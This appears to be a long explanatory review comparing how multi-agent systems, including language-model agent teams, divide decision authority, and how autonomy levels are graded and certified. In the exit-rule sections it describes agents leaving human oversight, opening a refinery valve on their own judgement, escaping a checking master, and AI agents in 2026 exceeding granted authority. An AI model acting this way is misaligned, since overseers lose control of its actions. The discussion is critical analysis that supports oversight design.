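The shape of the hierarchy also matters, and the best shape depends on whether sending messages or reading them takes longer. Suppose 81 agents report to one leader through layers of managers. If the leader and every manager have three direct subordinates each, a report passes along four links to reach the leader. If they have nine each, it passes along only two, but each manager has three times as many reports to read.

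Teams of AI agents built on language models face a similar trade-off. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that slow members delayed teams with preassigned work by a median of 2.64 seconds, compared with 1.42 seconds for decentralized teams. But fixed assignments and central coordination can reduce overhead and make a team's work more consistent.

The best arrangement can also depend on how long the agents can spend thinking. In *A Decision-Theoretic Characterization of Organizational Influences*, Sleight and Durfee (2012) simulated two firefighting agents and two fires on a small grid. The agents could not communicate. In one arrangement, each agent fought fires only in its own half of the grid. In others, their areas overlapped. Sleight and Durfee also calculated the best joint plan.

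Over 1,500 random starts, the joint plan scored highest, at −14.37, and the separate halves scored lowest, at −16.15. Scores closer to zero mean less burning. But the joint plan took more than 24 seconds to compute, while the separate halves took about a hundredth of a second. When the fires kept burning while the agents planned, the separate halves did best on slow computers, overlapping areas on faster ones, and the joint plan only when computation was very fast.

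### Firefighters that change their organization

Sleight and Durfee then let ten agents question their own organization. Every 20 episodes, the simulator chose at random whether fires would be more common towards the east or the west of a larger grid. The agents had three ways of dividing up the grid: one for eastern fires, one for western fires and a general one.

After each episode, the agents pooled what they had seen and estimated how likely each pattern was. They then adopted the organization with the highest value of

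expected score − cost of switching

This is close to Martin and Barber's desirability rating, and the expected scores likewise came from earlier simulations.

Agents that kept either specialized organization throughout did badly, and those that kept the general one did better. Agents that could switch usually did better still. But when switching had little overhead, agents that gave too little weight to past episodes could mistake one unusual episode for a change of pattern and switch needlessly. Sleight and Durfee conclude that agents must balance responsiveness against the overhead of reorganizing. Martin and Barber's scheme uses a penalty for leaving a framework to strike the same balance.

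The agents could switch organizations only between episodes, so this experiment supports reorganizing for a new problem but not in the middle of one. Switching changed which fires each agent was responsible for, not who gave the orders. In Barber and Martin's terms, the agents were locally autonomous under all three organizations.

### Five arrangements of language-model agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of arrangements for language-model agents. Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, each with a single agent and four kinds of group. One model was unavailable for two of the sets, which left 260 configurations. They kept the prompts, tools and total amount of computation the same across configurations, so each member of a group had less computation available than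 an agent working alone.

Kim and colleagues define the groups mainly by which agents can exchange messages. Some groups have an orchestrator, an agent that divides up the task and combines the results. The arrangements translate into Barber and Martin's terms roughly as follows:

| Arrangement | Who decides about the task | Who carries out the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | The agent | The agent |
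| Independent | Each agent, about its own attempt | Each agent |
| Centralized | The orchestrator | The other agents |
| Decentralized | All the agents, through debate | All the agents |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator | The other agents, which can also talk to one another |

The single agent and the independent agents are locally autonomous. An orchestrator is a master, its workers are command-driven, and the members of a decentralized group are in true consensus.

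The translation fails in two places. Centralized and hybrid groups have the same decision-making framework, because letting workers talk to one another changes what they know but not who has authority over them. In an independent group, the last step joins the agents' outputs without comparing them, so no agent decides the group's final answer.

The table shows the single agent's average success rate on four of the task sets, and how much higher or lower each group's rate was, as a percentage of the single agent's.

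| Tasks | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |

In web research, decentralized groups did 9.2% better than a single agent, centralized groups did about the same, and independent groups did 35% worse. On command-line tasks, independent groups did 1.7% better and centralized groups 19.2% worse. Across all six sets, the groups averaged 0.3% worse than a single agent.

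The records of individual runs help explain the extremes. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralized group split this task among three agents, but only one did necessary work. Of the other two, one researched the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and one checked an inventory that everyone could already see. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while others studied the news and the effects on operations, so the orchestrator had useful findings to combine.

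These results are good evidence that the best arrangement varies between tasks. The variation is fairly predictable. A statistical model based on features of the task, the language model and the group correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the configurations that Kim and colleagues held back for testing, while a random choice would be right 20% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also state that the ranking of the arrangements was stable across task sets, which is hard to reconcile with their results. Centralized groups ranked first of the four kinds of group in financial analysis but third in planning, and did worse than independent groups on command-line tasks.

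Their most reliable finding is that groups help less once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is partly because a higher success rate leaves less room to improve. A group can nearly triple a success rate of 34.9%, but it can raise a rate of 62.9% by at most 59%. That limit does not explain why groups did much worse than a single agent at planning, where the members spent much of a limited budget on coordinating.

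All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much stronger. If the finding holds for them, a single agent should now be the best choice for more of these tasks. Groups could still help with harder tasks.

### A comparison that disagrees about which arrangement is best

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANTA*, compared a single agent with six fixed group arrangements, all using Google's Gemma 4 model. They took 30 questions from each of five task sets and ran each question three times. Kim and colleagues had also used two of these task sets.

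The results on those two sets were nearly opposite. In Minecraft planning, a single agent succeeded 61.1% of the time, while four of the six groups succeeded 72% to 74% of the time. On workplace tasks, a single agent succeeded 41.1% of the time, while five of the six groups succeeded 17% to 23% of the time. The sixth, whose members voted on an answer, matched the single agent.

Huang and colleagues used one model, and their fixed groups consumed on average between four and nine times as many tokens (small units of text) as the single agent, whereas Kim and colleagues had kept the budgets equal in the earlier experiment. A group may therefore help with planning when its members have plenty of tokens and harm it when they have to share a small budget. That would fit the firefighters, whose best arrangement also depended on the resources that thinking required. It doesn't explain the workplace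 tasks, where most groups did badly despite their larger budgets.

In both studies, the best arrangement varied with the task, though the studies differ on which arrangement suits which task. In *MANTA*, voting scored 41.1% on workplace tasks, compared with 20.0% for an orchestrator that led a discussion. In web research, the orchestrator did better, with 64.4% to voting's 43.3%. Each answer counts for only 1.1 percentage points, so one or two lucky answers can't explain these gaps.

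*AdaptOrch* (2026) describes a method that chooses an arrangement for each task and reports improvements of 12% to 23% over fixed arrangements. It leaves changing the arrangement during a task to future work, so its results support choosing carefully at the start. Agents could do that without any way to change their framework later.

### Orders and suggestions

Kim and colleagues' groups differ in who talks to whom as well as in who decides, so their results cannot show how much authority matters by itself. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) came closer to isolating its effect. For each of 43 laptops, two teams of five agents each wrote a report from product data and customer reviews. Both teams had the same models in the same roles, but the manager could order up to two revisions in the hierarchical team and could only comment in the flat one.

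In Barber and Martin's terms, the hierarchical manager decides about revisions and the other agents must carry them out, while the flat manager can influence what the others believe but can't assign them revisions.

A panel of five language models rated the flat teams' reports slightly more useful than the hierarchical teams' reports, at 4.72 out of 5 against 4.62. The hierarchical teams also used 51.5% more tokens. Their writers' first drafts closely resembled the flat teams' reports in length, vocabulary and caution. But when the manager ordered a revision, the writer typically kept most of the text and added cautious words such as "may" and "could".

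The difference in quality is much less certain than the extra cost. Two people compared the reports on 20 of the laptops and preferred the flat team's in 21 of 39 choices. The hierarchical manager also read all of the team's work, while the flat manager read only the latest piece, so authority was not quite the only difference.

This experiment covered one kind of task and had no single-agent baseline, so it does not test whether the best arrangement varies. It does raise the problem that a language model may do its work differently because someone has ordered it to. The radar agents didn't have this problem, because an agent ordered to frequency 7 transmits exactly as it would if it had chosen that frequency itself. For language models, changing who must obey can change the quality of the work as well as the allocation of control.

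Communication links between agents can matter even when no agent has authority over another. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) kept the model and prompts the same and varied only which agents could communicate. Groups agreed consistently only when every agent could reach every other. A decision-making framework doesn't record these links, so two groups with the same framework could perform very differently.

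A group can also have more than one pattern of communication. The trained groups in *Avalon-M1* (2026) passed private messages through a central agent, while their members paid close attention to one another's public messages. Neither "centralized" nor "decentralized" fully describes such a group.

### Reorganizing during a task

Huang and colleagues mainly wanted to build a group that could reorganize while working. In their system, MANTA, a planner chooses an arrangement for the task and the agents work for one turn. An auditor then looks for signs of poor teamwork, such as an answer that no agent has checked. If it finds a serious problem, the planner can change the arrangement once before a final turn.

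Only some of these changes alter an agent's level of autonomy. In one example, a worker with too much to do got its own subordinates, which made it a master for its part of the task. In another, several agents repeated the same action, so the planner made them work one after another. This changed the order of the work but not who made decisions about it.

Huang and colleagues tested the system with and without reorganization on four task sets. The last column shows the tokens per run divided by the success rate.

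| | Success rate | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reorganization | 71.7% | 100,315 | about 140,000 |
| Without reorganization | 60.8% | 72,105 | about 119,000 |

Reorganization raised the success rate by almost 11 percentage points and used about 259,000 more tokens for each additional task solved. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of a solved task. The token figure is uncertain, because Huang and colleagues elsewhere report only 77,652 tokens per run for the full system. At that rate, the system would use about 108,000 tokens per solved task, fewer than without reorganization.

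This is the most direct evidence here that switching arrangements during a task can help, but the reason for the gain is unclear. A group that reorganizes also gets another turn to work on the problem, and some of the improvement may come from that extra turn. A fairer comparison would be with a group that kept its arrangement and had the same chance to try again.

The choice of starting arrangement mattered even more. When every group had to start with a coordinator and workers, the success rate fell to 57.5%, even though the groups could still reorganize later.

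It is also unclear whether the best arrangement changed during these tasks. A group that adds a checker after producing a doubtful answer may have needed one from the beginning. For the radar groups, the best arrangement could change during a task, because consensus could be the right choice until the radios failed. None of the language-model studies discussed here measures which arrangement is best at each stage of a task, so they cannot distinguish a real change from the correction of an early mistake.

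The auditor's record shows how hard it is to recognize when a change is needed. Across 450 runs, it raised a serious concern in 75 of the 117 that ended with a wrong answer, but also in about 125 that ended with a right one. Those 125 may not all be false alarms, since some may have ended well because the group reorganized. The 42 wrong answers it missed are a clearer weakness, and such misses can happen when agents agree on a mistake without any visible sign of trouble.

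Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues studied teams that revise their plan as they work in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026). A lead agent divides the task into subtasks. Workers can then propose new subtasks or claim ones that are ready, while the lead approves changes and reassigns stalled work. In 300 trials on data analysis, debugging and programming, these teams averaged 47.5% on a scaled measure of token cost, compared with 86.9% for teams that could not revise their initial plan.

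That is good evidence for revising a plan during a task, even with the overhead of the revisions included, but weaker evidence for changing who decides. The workers have some say in the plan and the lead has more, much like the supervised and supervisory roles in Barber and Martin's fuller notation, but these roles stay the same throughout. The trials also had no single-agent baseline, so they do not show that a team did better than one agent would have.

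*Autonomous Topology Mutation* (Sidik, Levi and Kimhi, 2026) describes a system that changes who decides. When an agent shows signs of overload, the system replaces it with a coordinator and two specialists, which divide its tools between them. A master with two followers thus replaces an agent that worked alone. Before the change takes effect, the old and new arrangements both work on the next five tasks, and the user sees only the old one's answers. The system adopts the new arrangement if it succeeds at least as often and either works faster or exposes sensitive information less.

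This trial tests the new arrangement on current work, which avoids a weakness of the radar experiments, where agents relied on records of earlier runs. In tests with simulated tools, splitting the agent raised success on programming tasks from 3.3% to 61.7%. But the original agent failed almost every time, so there was a lot of room for improvement. A group that already worked fairly well would be a harder test.

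The trial also roughly doubles the number of calls to the language model for five tasks, because it runs both arrangements. If the workload changes again after ten tasks, the trial increases the total number of calls by about 50%. Over 1,000 tasks, the increase is about 0.5%. Because the trial lasts five tasks, it can't help with a problem that arises and passes within a single task.

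## How does a level for each goal differ from one fixed level for a whole system?

Barber and Martin's scheme grades autonomy separately for each goal. It therefore doesn't provide a single grade for a whole system, which designers, buyers and regulators often want so they can print it on a label or write it into a contract.

The best-known scales of autonomy were mostly meant to describe something narrower than a whole system, such as one job, one feature of a car or one agent's dealings with its user, even though they seem to give the whole system a single level.

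### Ten levels for a person and a computer

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control undersea vehicles remotely and proposed ten levels for dividing a job between a person and a computer. At level 1, the person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to carry out. Over the next few levels, the computer offers options and then recommends one. At level 5, it chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time. Above that, it does the job alone, and at level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell the person.

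Barber and Martin's notation can't distinguish level 5 from level 6 of the older scale, because it lists who decides but doesn't record approvals or vetoes. The older scale is more precise for one person and one computer.

*Autonomy Reconsidered* points out that these levels take the computer's abilities for granted and specify who is responsible for starting, stopping or intervening in what it does. They describe a relationship, which can vary within one system. An undersea vehicle might operate at level 7 when holding its depth but only suggest which object to pick up.

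Sheridan's later work allowed one system to have several levels of automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into four kinds of function, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a radar warning system could gather and analyse signals automatically but leave the choice of response to an officer.

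This gives a system four levels instead of one, but it divides the work by stage rather than by goal. An agent with three goals could have a level for each stage of each goal, twelve in all, which would be informative but hard to read quickly.

### Six levels for driving features

The levels most people have heard of are probably those for self-driving cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an association of engineers, defines six:

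- Level 0: the driver does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or brief emergency braking.
- Level 1: the feature either steers or controls the speed.
- Level 2: the feature does both, while the driver watches the road and supervises.
- Level 3: the feature does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks.
- Level 4: the feature does all the driving in certain conditions and deals with its own failures.
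- Level 5: the feature does the same wherever a typical human driver could reasonably drive.

SAE International applies its driving automation levels to whichever feature is in use, though people often speak of a "Level 2 car". In its example, one car has cruise control at Level 1, highway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated parking at Level 4. The same car is at Level 0 when the driver turns them all off. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* says the levels apply to features and not vehicles because a feature may not always be engaged or even available.

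SAE International also treats the levels as names for different kinds of feature, not as quantities, so averaging the four features' levels and calling the car "Level 2.5" would make no sense. Each feature has exactly one level, never a fraction.

The manufacturer assigns the level based on how it designed the feature, so nobody has to measure the level on the road. The level specifies what the person and the feature are each supposed to do, not how well they do it. A driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control is still the driver, and the feature is still at Level 1.

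Even Level 5 covers only some of the decisions in a journey. SAE International excludes the choice of destination and travel time from the driving task. In Barber and Martin's terms, a Level 5 car can be command-driven about where to go and locally autonomous about how to drive there. If the operator of a ride-hailing fleet let software choose the destinations too, the cars would still be Level 5.

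### Five roles for an agent's user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as how far its developer designed it to operate without its user's involvement. They illustrate their five levels with one agent that has the same model, tools and computer throughout. The request is also the same each time: to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the user's role changes:

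1. Operator: the user plans and directs the research, and the agent helps on request, for instance by summarizing a report.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent plan together and divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it.
3. Consultant: the agent plans and does the work but asks for advice. The user can request changes but can't take over.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for an important action.
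5. Observer: the agent does everything. The user can watch, and can stop it only with an emergency off-switch.

In the example, autonomy is separate from capability, since the agent is equally capable at all five levels. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they describe as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision.

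This scale is the closest of the three to one fixed level for a whole system, because the developer chooses a level for the agent as a whole. But the agent's freedom can vary from task to task. In the Level 2 example, the user assigns the reading to the agent and does the data analysis. At Level 4, the user can specify in advance which actions need approval. Barber and Martin would record these as different arrangements for different goals.

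Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another agent. If a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialist agent, the person is the chatbot's user and the chatbot is the specialist's user. The specialist's level describes only its freedom from the chatbot.

### The gradings compared

The last row of this table describes a pure case of one fixed level, which none of the three scales quite matches.

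| Grading | What it grades | Relative to whom | Who sets it | When it can change | Does it record who must obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A level for each goal | An agent's part in decisions about one goal | All other agents, including people | The agents, by agreement, within the designer's options | While the agents work | Yes, the framework lists them |
| Ten levels | How a person and a computer divide a job | The person | Usually the designer | In principle, at any point in the job | Partly: whose approval the computer needs |
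| Driving levels | A driving feature in use | The human user | The manufacturer | When the manufacturer redesigns the feature, though the user can switch features during a trip | Partly: what the user must do, such as take over at Level 3 |
| User roles | An agent with a particular design and setting | Whoever made the request | The developer | When the developer changes the design | Partly: only for the agent and its user |
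| One fixed level | A whole system | Usually its user | A designer, assessor or regulator | When someone reassesses the system | No |

Barber and Martin's grading differs from one fixed level in two ways. Each goal has its own level, and the levels can change during operation. A system could have either feature without the other. For example, a company might always let its software order stationery but never let it sign a contract, so the levels would differ by goal but stay fixed. A machine with one dial for its overall autonomy would have a single level that changes. An argument for one feature is therefore not necessarily an argument for the other.

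The scales also differ in detail. Feng and colleagues define three roles between the user who directs everything and the user who only watches, where Barber and Martin name only one position, consensus. But Barber and Martin's framework can describe any number of agents, while the other scales describe one agent or feature and one user at a time.

### Combining several levels into one

Barber and Martin allow for an agent's overall autonomy, but it depends heavily on how important each goal is judged to be.

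Take the earlier agent whose shares in the decisions about its frequency, position and maintenance were 0, 1/3 and 1. A simple way to combine them is to give each goal a weight for its importance, with the weights adding up to 1:

overall autonomy = (w₁ × 0) + (w₂ × 1/3) + (w₃ × 1)

| Judgement of importance | Frequency (w₁) | Position (w₂) | Maintenance (w₃) | Overall autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
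| All equally important | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.44 |
| Frequency matters most | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| Maintenance matters most | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.83 |

The agent is the same in every row. A radar officer might call it barely autonomous while a maintenance engineer calls it highly autonomous, even if they agree on everything it does. Depending on the weights chosen, it could get any score from 0 to 1.

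An average with equal weights depends on how the designer divides up the goals, so equal weights are not a neutral choice. Suppose the designer lists maintenance of the engine, the hull and the radar as three goals instead of one. The agent then has five goals with shares of 0, 1/3, 1, 1 and 1, and its average rises from 0.44 to 0.67.

The weights can also change which of two agents ranks higher. A second agent with an equal one-third share in all three decisions scores 0.33 whatever the weights. It ranks below the first agent if the goals are equally important, and above it if frequency matters most. One agent ranks at least as high as another under every set of weights only if it has at least as much control over every goal.

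An assessor could avoid weighting the goals by grading the agent on its highest share, here 1. This is a cautious rule for safety because it draws attention to any goal the agent pursues without anyone else's involvement. But an agent that decides alone only about cleaning its own deck would get the same grade as one that decides alone about everything. To prevent that, the assessor would have to choose which goals count, which is again a judgement of importance.

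### The case for a single level

A single level can still be useful despite the need for such a judgement, because most people who buy or use a system can't examine its goals one by one. An assessor who does this and publishes the result saves them a lot of work.

A driver can learn from the level whether it is safe to fall asleep. It isn't safe at Level 3, because the driver must be ready to take over, but it is at Level 4 while the feature is in use, because the feature can bring the car to safety if the driver doesn't respond. A full list of what the software controls would be a poor substitute. SAE International gives clarifying the driver's role as the first purpose of its levels.

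One fixed level for a whole system also makes it easier to compare products. Drivers have the same basic responsibility when using two Level 3 features from different companies, even if one feature drives much better than the other. Comparing two agents goal by goal is harder when they have different goals.

Rules also need short descriptions. The standards organization ANSI (2018) notes that the US Department of Transportation used Levels 3 to 5 to define "highly automated vehicles". According to the trade publication Autonomous Vehicle International, the industry has looked to the SAE levels since 2014 for precise wording in laws, regulations and standards. A lawmaker would struggle to write a similar rule with a separate level for every goal that a car's software might pursue.

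Feng and colleagues propose certificates for AI agents that would work in a similar way. A developer would submit a working agent to an independent body, along with evidence that it never exceeds a particular level. If the body's own tests confirmed this, it would issue a certificate with the highest level at which that agent may operate, given its model, tools and setting. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before working with the agent. If the developer added a tool or moved the agent to a new setting, it would have to renew the certificate, since either change could affect when the agent needs its user.

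Another argument for keeping levels fixed is that a tester has less to check. A group of three agents has 49 possible frameworks for one goal. If it has three goals and can choose a framework for each independently, there are 49³ = 117,649 combinations. Allowing only five frameworks for each goal would reduce this to 125, and fixing every framework in advance would leave only one. A fault that appears in a single combination is much easier to miss when there are thousands. Fixed levels also let the people who work with the agents learn their own part once, without keeping track of who is in charge.

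### What a single level leaves out

A single level for a whole system can leave out important facts that its reader needs. For example, two office agents could both work at Feng and colleagues' Level 4, but one needs approval to make payments and not to delete files, while the other needs the reverse. A company that cares mainly about its money should prefer the first, but it can't tell them apart by level. Their certificates could list the actions that need approval, but the company would then be choosing by the list rather than the level.

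The driving levels avoid much of this problem because each one applies to a feature with a fairly narrow purpose, such as automated parking. General-purpose agents are harder to describe with one level because the same agent may write a letter, spend money and change a database.

A single level also leaves out relations among agents. Suppose two groups of three ships choose their radar frequencies without human involvement. In the first group, one agent gives orders to the others, and in the second, each agent decides for itself. An assessor who asks only how much a person is involved will give both groups the highest level. But if the agent that gives the orders breaks down, the other ships in the first group have nobody to choose their frequencies, while a breakdown in the second group directly affects only one ship.

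Feng and colleagues can describe some of these relations because they allow one agent to be another's user. But no single role describes an agent that serves several users in different ways. For example, a medical agent might need a doctor's approval for the doctor's requests but work without interruption on a chatbot's requests. The doctor would then be an approver and the chatbot an observer.

Allowing agents to be users creates another problem. Two agents could make requests of each other and approve each other's important actions. No person need be involved, yet both agents would be at Level 4, which suggests that someone is supervising them. A certificate for agents that work in groups should therefore specify whether the approver has to be human.

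Feng and colleagues suggest that developers could use certificates to decide which agents to combine. If every agent were at Level 1, they would all wait for someone to give them tasks. If every agent were at Level 5, they might communicate so little that people would find the group hard to steer or debug. Feng and colleagues think that a mixture of levels, or many collaborative agents at Level 2, would probably work better.

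Barber and Martin's guess that a mixture of levels is usually better is reasonable, but they don't test it, and the success of radar agents that all acted alone gives some reason to doubt it. Even if the guess is right, a list of levels doesn't show which agent should take orders from which.

### The Defense Science Board's criticism

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the US Defense Science Board, criticized levels of autonomy more broadly. The board advises the Secretary of Defense. Its task force reviewed many Defense Department-funded studies of autonomy levels, found the levels "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process", and recommended that the department abandon them.

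One of its reasons is close to Barber and Martin's. A person may control some of a mission's many functions while a computer handles others, so a system can be at several levels at once. The division of work can also change between phases of the mission. A drone might take off automatically, let its operator choose what to photograph, and fly home by itself if it loses contact.

The task force blamed much of the trouble on a misreading of Sheridan's levels. Sheridan had offered them as terms for describing how a person and a machine were interacting at a given moment. Developers later treated them as a plan for building better machines, with each level a harder target than the last. According to the task force, this led developers to focus on what the computer could do alone and neglect the people who had to work with it. The resulting systems coped badly with surprises and needed extra staff.

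The task force reached this conclusion by reviewing military programs. It did not compare projects that used levels with similar projects that did not. The most striking figure it reports is that 170 people might support a single combat air patrol by drones, but it attributes this to demand for far more coverage than planners had expected, with 85 patrol orbits instead of 20. A project that didn't use autonomy levels could have had the same difficulty.

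The task force proposed that, instead of using levels, designers consider which decisions belong to the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander, and how the division of work changes during a mission. It also proposed that they consider five trade-offs, such as that between performing as well as possible in expected conditions and coping with unexpected ones.

This fits well with grading each goal separately and letting the levels change. But it is a set of questions for designers and produces no grade that a regulator could put in a rule. The criticism is also mainly about design. A level can be a bad target for a drone's engineers and still be a good way to tell its operator what to expect.

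Taylor (2013) argues in *What to Automate* that when automation unexpectedly reduces efficiency, performance and safety, it is typically because designers set the type and level of automation in advance and never let them change. That may well be true, but giving each goal its own level wouldn't solve the problem if the designer then fixed all the levels. Some changes of level wouldn't help either, because an operator who doesn't notice the change may wait for the machine to act while the machine waits for the operator.

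### Measuring what agents do

All the levels discussed so far describe an intended arrangement, but an agent may not behave as its developer intended. Feng and colleagues therefore propose determining an agent's level by testing the least user involvement it needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it succeeds often enough, it is at Level 5. If not, it tries again with a user who can give approvals, then with one who can also give advice, and so on until it succeeds.

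They prefer this to an earlier proposal to judge an agent's autonomy by inspecting its code. Inspection is safer and takes fewer resources because nobody has to run the agent, but it does not show how the agent and its user interact.

However, the test partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to separate from autonomy. Suppose a developer designs an agent to work alone, but it succeeds only with a user's advice. The test would place it at Level 3, even though it needed the user because it lacked skill, not because it was designed to need one.

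The result also depends on the pass mark. An agent that completes 75% of each task's steps alone and 90% with a user's approvals would be at Level 5 if the pass mark were 70% and at Level 4 if it were 80%. A tester could reduce both problems by also recording how often the agent chooses to ask for help, whether or not it needs to.

*Autonomy Reconsidered* proposes a measure that makes no attempt to exclude capability. It starts with all the ways that events could unfold, within a time limit, when a robot follows its program. The robot's "fulfillment" is the proportion of these in which it reaches its goal without help:

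fulfillment = (successful courses of events) / (all possible courses of events)

A robot with a fulfillment of 1 always succeeds and never needs help. A simple cooling thermostat can achieve this, though it does very little. A second measure is therefore needed, the robot's "behavior potential", which is the whole range of things that could happen when it runs. The thermostat has perfect fulfillment but a small behavior potential, and keeping the measures separate avoids having to decide whether it is autonomous overall.

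The measure depends heavily on circumstances. In one simulation, a robot had to cross a 17 by 17 grid from one corner to the opposite corner. Its fulfillment was high when it moved in its chosen direction 90% of the time and had 60 steps, and low when it did so only 40% of the time and had 40 steps. The journey takes at least 32 moves, and even with no walls in the way, the robot in the second case would on average get only about 8 moves closer to its goal in the steps it had. By Barber and Martin's definition, the robot was equally autonomous in both cases.

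These measures describe different things, so a useful profile of an agent would keep them separate. For each goal, it could record who takes part in the decision, how often the agent succeeds alone and how often it asks for help. An agent that rarely succeeds alone and rarely asks for help deserves particular attention, but an overall autonomy score could easily hide it.

### Using both gradings together

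A fixed level and a level for each goal can work together if the fixed level sets a limit. Suppose a navy requires a person to approve any change of course. The agents on three ships could still plan a new course by consensus or let one agent plan it for all three, and they could switch between the two as conditions changed. The navy would know what part a person plays in the decision, however the agents divided the planning.

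The limit has to apply to each goal that matters, not to an average across goals. If the navy only required the agents' average autonomy to stay below 0.5, an agent could take complete control of its course and offset that by giving up control of its maintenance. The rule should also specify whose involvement it requires, or one agent's approval of another's plan might satisfy it.

A decision-making framework has no way to represent approvals, so the designer would have to store the approval requirement separately and make sure no new framework removes it.

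An assessor certifying the group would have to test every framework the agents could adopt, since a limit that holds under one might fail under another. That is practical with a short list of permitted frameworks but probably not with thousands. If the agents later gained a new framework, it would be sensible to renew the certificate, as Feng and colleagues recommend after an agent gains a new tool.

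A fixed level for the whole system conflicts with a level for each goal if the fixed rule also specifies how the agents must organize themselves. A certificate that required one particular agent to choose all the frequencies would be easy to check, but it would forbid the other two from choosing their own when they lost contact with that agent, even if their radars were interfering with each other.

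## Who should be allowed to change an agent's level?

In Martin and Barber's 2006 system, an agent needs the others' consent to enter a shared framework but not to leave it. To leave, it only has to tell them and count a penalty against its decision. A command-driven agent can therefore end its subordination, then become locally autonomous by setting up a framework containing only itself, which no other agent has to accept.

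A master in this system can assign tasks to other agents, but it can't make them stay under its control, much as an employer can't stop staff from resigning.

A designer could keep every agent in its framework by setting the penalty for leaving at 1 or more. The benefit of leaving can never exceed 1, because an agent can't remove more interference than there is. But a single penalty applies whether or not the master is working, so it would also keep an agent under a master that had stopped working.

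### Why free exit suited the radar agents

If leaving required the master's permission, a follower that had lost contact with its master could never get it.

The radar agents also had little reason to misuse the rule, since each judged a change by its effect on the whole group. Because the agents had the same abilities, a follower's judgement was as good as its master's, unless one had better information. If a follower left by mistake, radar interference increased until the agents found a better arrangement.

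### When a mistake costs more

Martin and Barber acknowledge that other systems have different reasons for adjusting autonomy. Software that explores Mars or monitors an oil refinery has different abilities from the people in charge of it, and those people want to be able to intervene for safety. Their framework allows a person to be the master. But under the 2006 exit rule, a refinery agent could tell its operator that it was no longer taking part and then open a valve on its own judgement.

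Under the rule, the follower judges when it should stop obeying. This is a mistake if the operator took charge because the follower's judgement was poor.

The stakes also affect how sure an agent should be. Suppose it gains G by leaving when it is right and loses L when it is wrong, and p is the probability that it is right. On average, leaving pays only if:

p > L / (G + L)

The agent has to be right more than half the time if the gain and the loss are equal, and more than 99.9% of the time if the loss is 999 times the gain.

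In principle, an agent could include that loss in its estimate of performance. But the radar agents based their estimates on 200 earlier runs of each case. If an accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in each run, there would be about an 82% chance that it never happened in 200 runs. An agent relying on those records would then treat the risk as zero.

All this assumes that the agent is trying to do what its operator wants. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents exceeded the authority people gave them. An agent with its own aims might leave a framework because its master was checking its work.

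### Rules enforced from outside

One alternative is to put the limits where the agent can't change them. Bradshaw and colleagues' system KAoS does this with policies, which are rules that permit, forbid or require particular actions. *Toward trustworthy adjustable autonomy in KAoS* describes policies as a way to regulate parts of a system without changing their code or "requiring the cooperation of the components being governed". People can therefore adjust an agent's autonomy by changing a policy.

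At the refinery, one policy might forbid the agent from opening a certain valve without the operator's approval, and another might require it to report every change in pressure. If separate software controls access to the valve, the valve will stay shut even if the agent leaves its decision-making framework.

Software between the agent and the valve can enforce prohibitions more easily than requirements. It can block a command, but it can't make an uncooperative agent write an honest report. It can only detect that a report is missing and alert someone.

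A policy could also govern when a follower may leave its master. A navy might allow this only after ten minutes without contact, which would preserve the main benefit of free exit. The navy would still have to decide who may change the policy, because followers who could change it would be as free to leave as before.

### Planned transfers of control

A person with the final say may not be available when a decision is due. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied this problem with Electric Elves, a system of software assistants at the University of Southern California. Each assistant, called Friday, acted for one member of a research group. One of its jobs was to tell the other members whether its user would be on time for a meeting. The user usually knew this better than Friday but was often busy.

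The first version of Friday learned from examples when to ask its user, then waited indefinitely for an answer while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. Scerri and colleagues added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided for itself. This led one Friday to wrongly cancel the group's weekly research meeting when the limit ran out, and another, following a rule it had learned, to postpone a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

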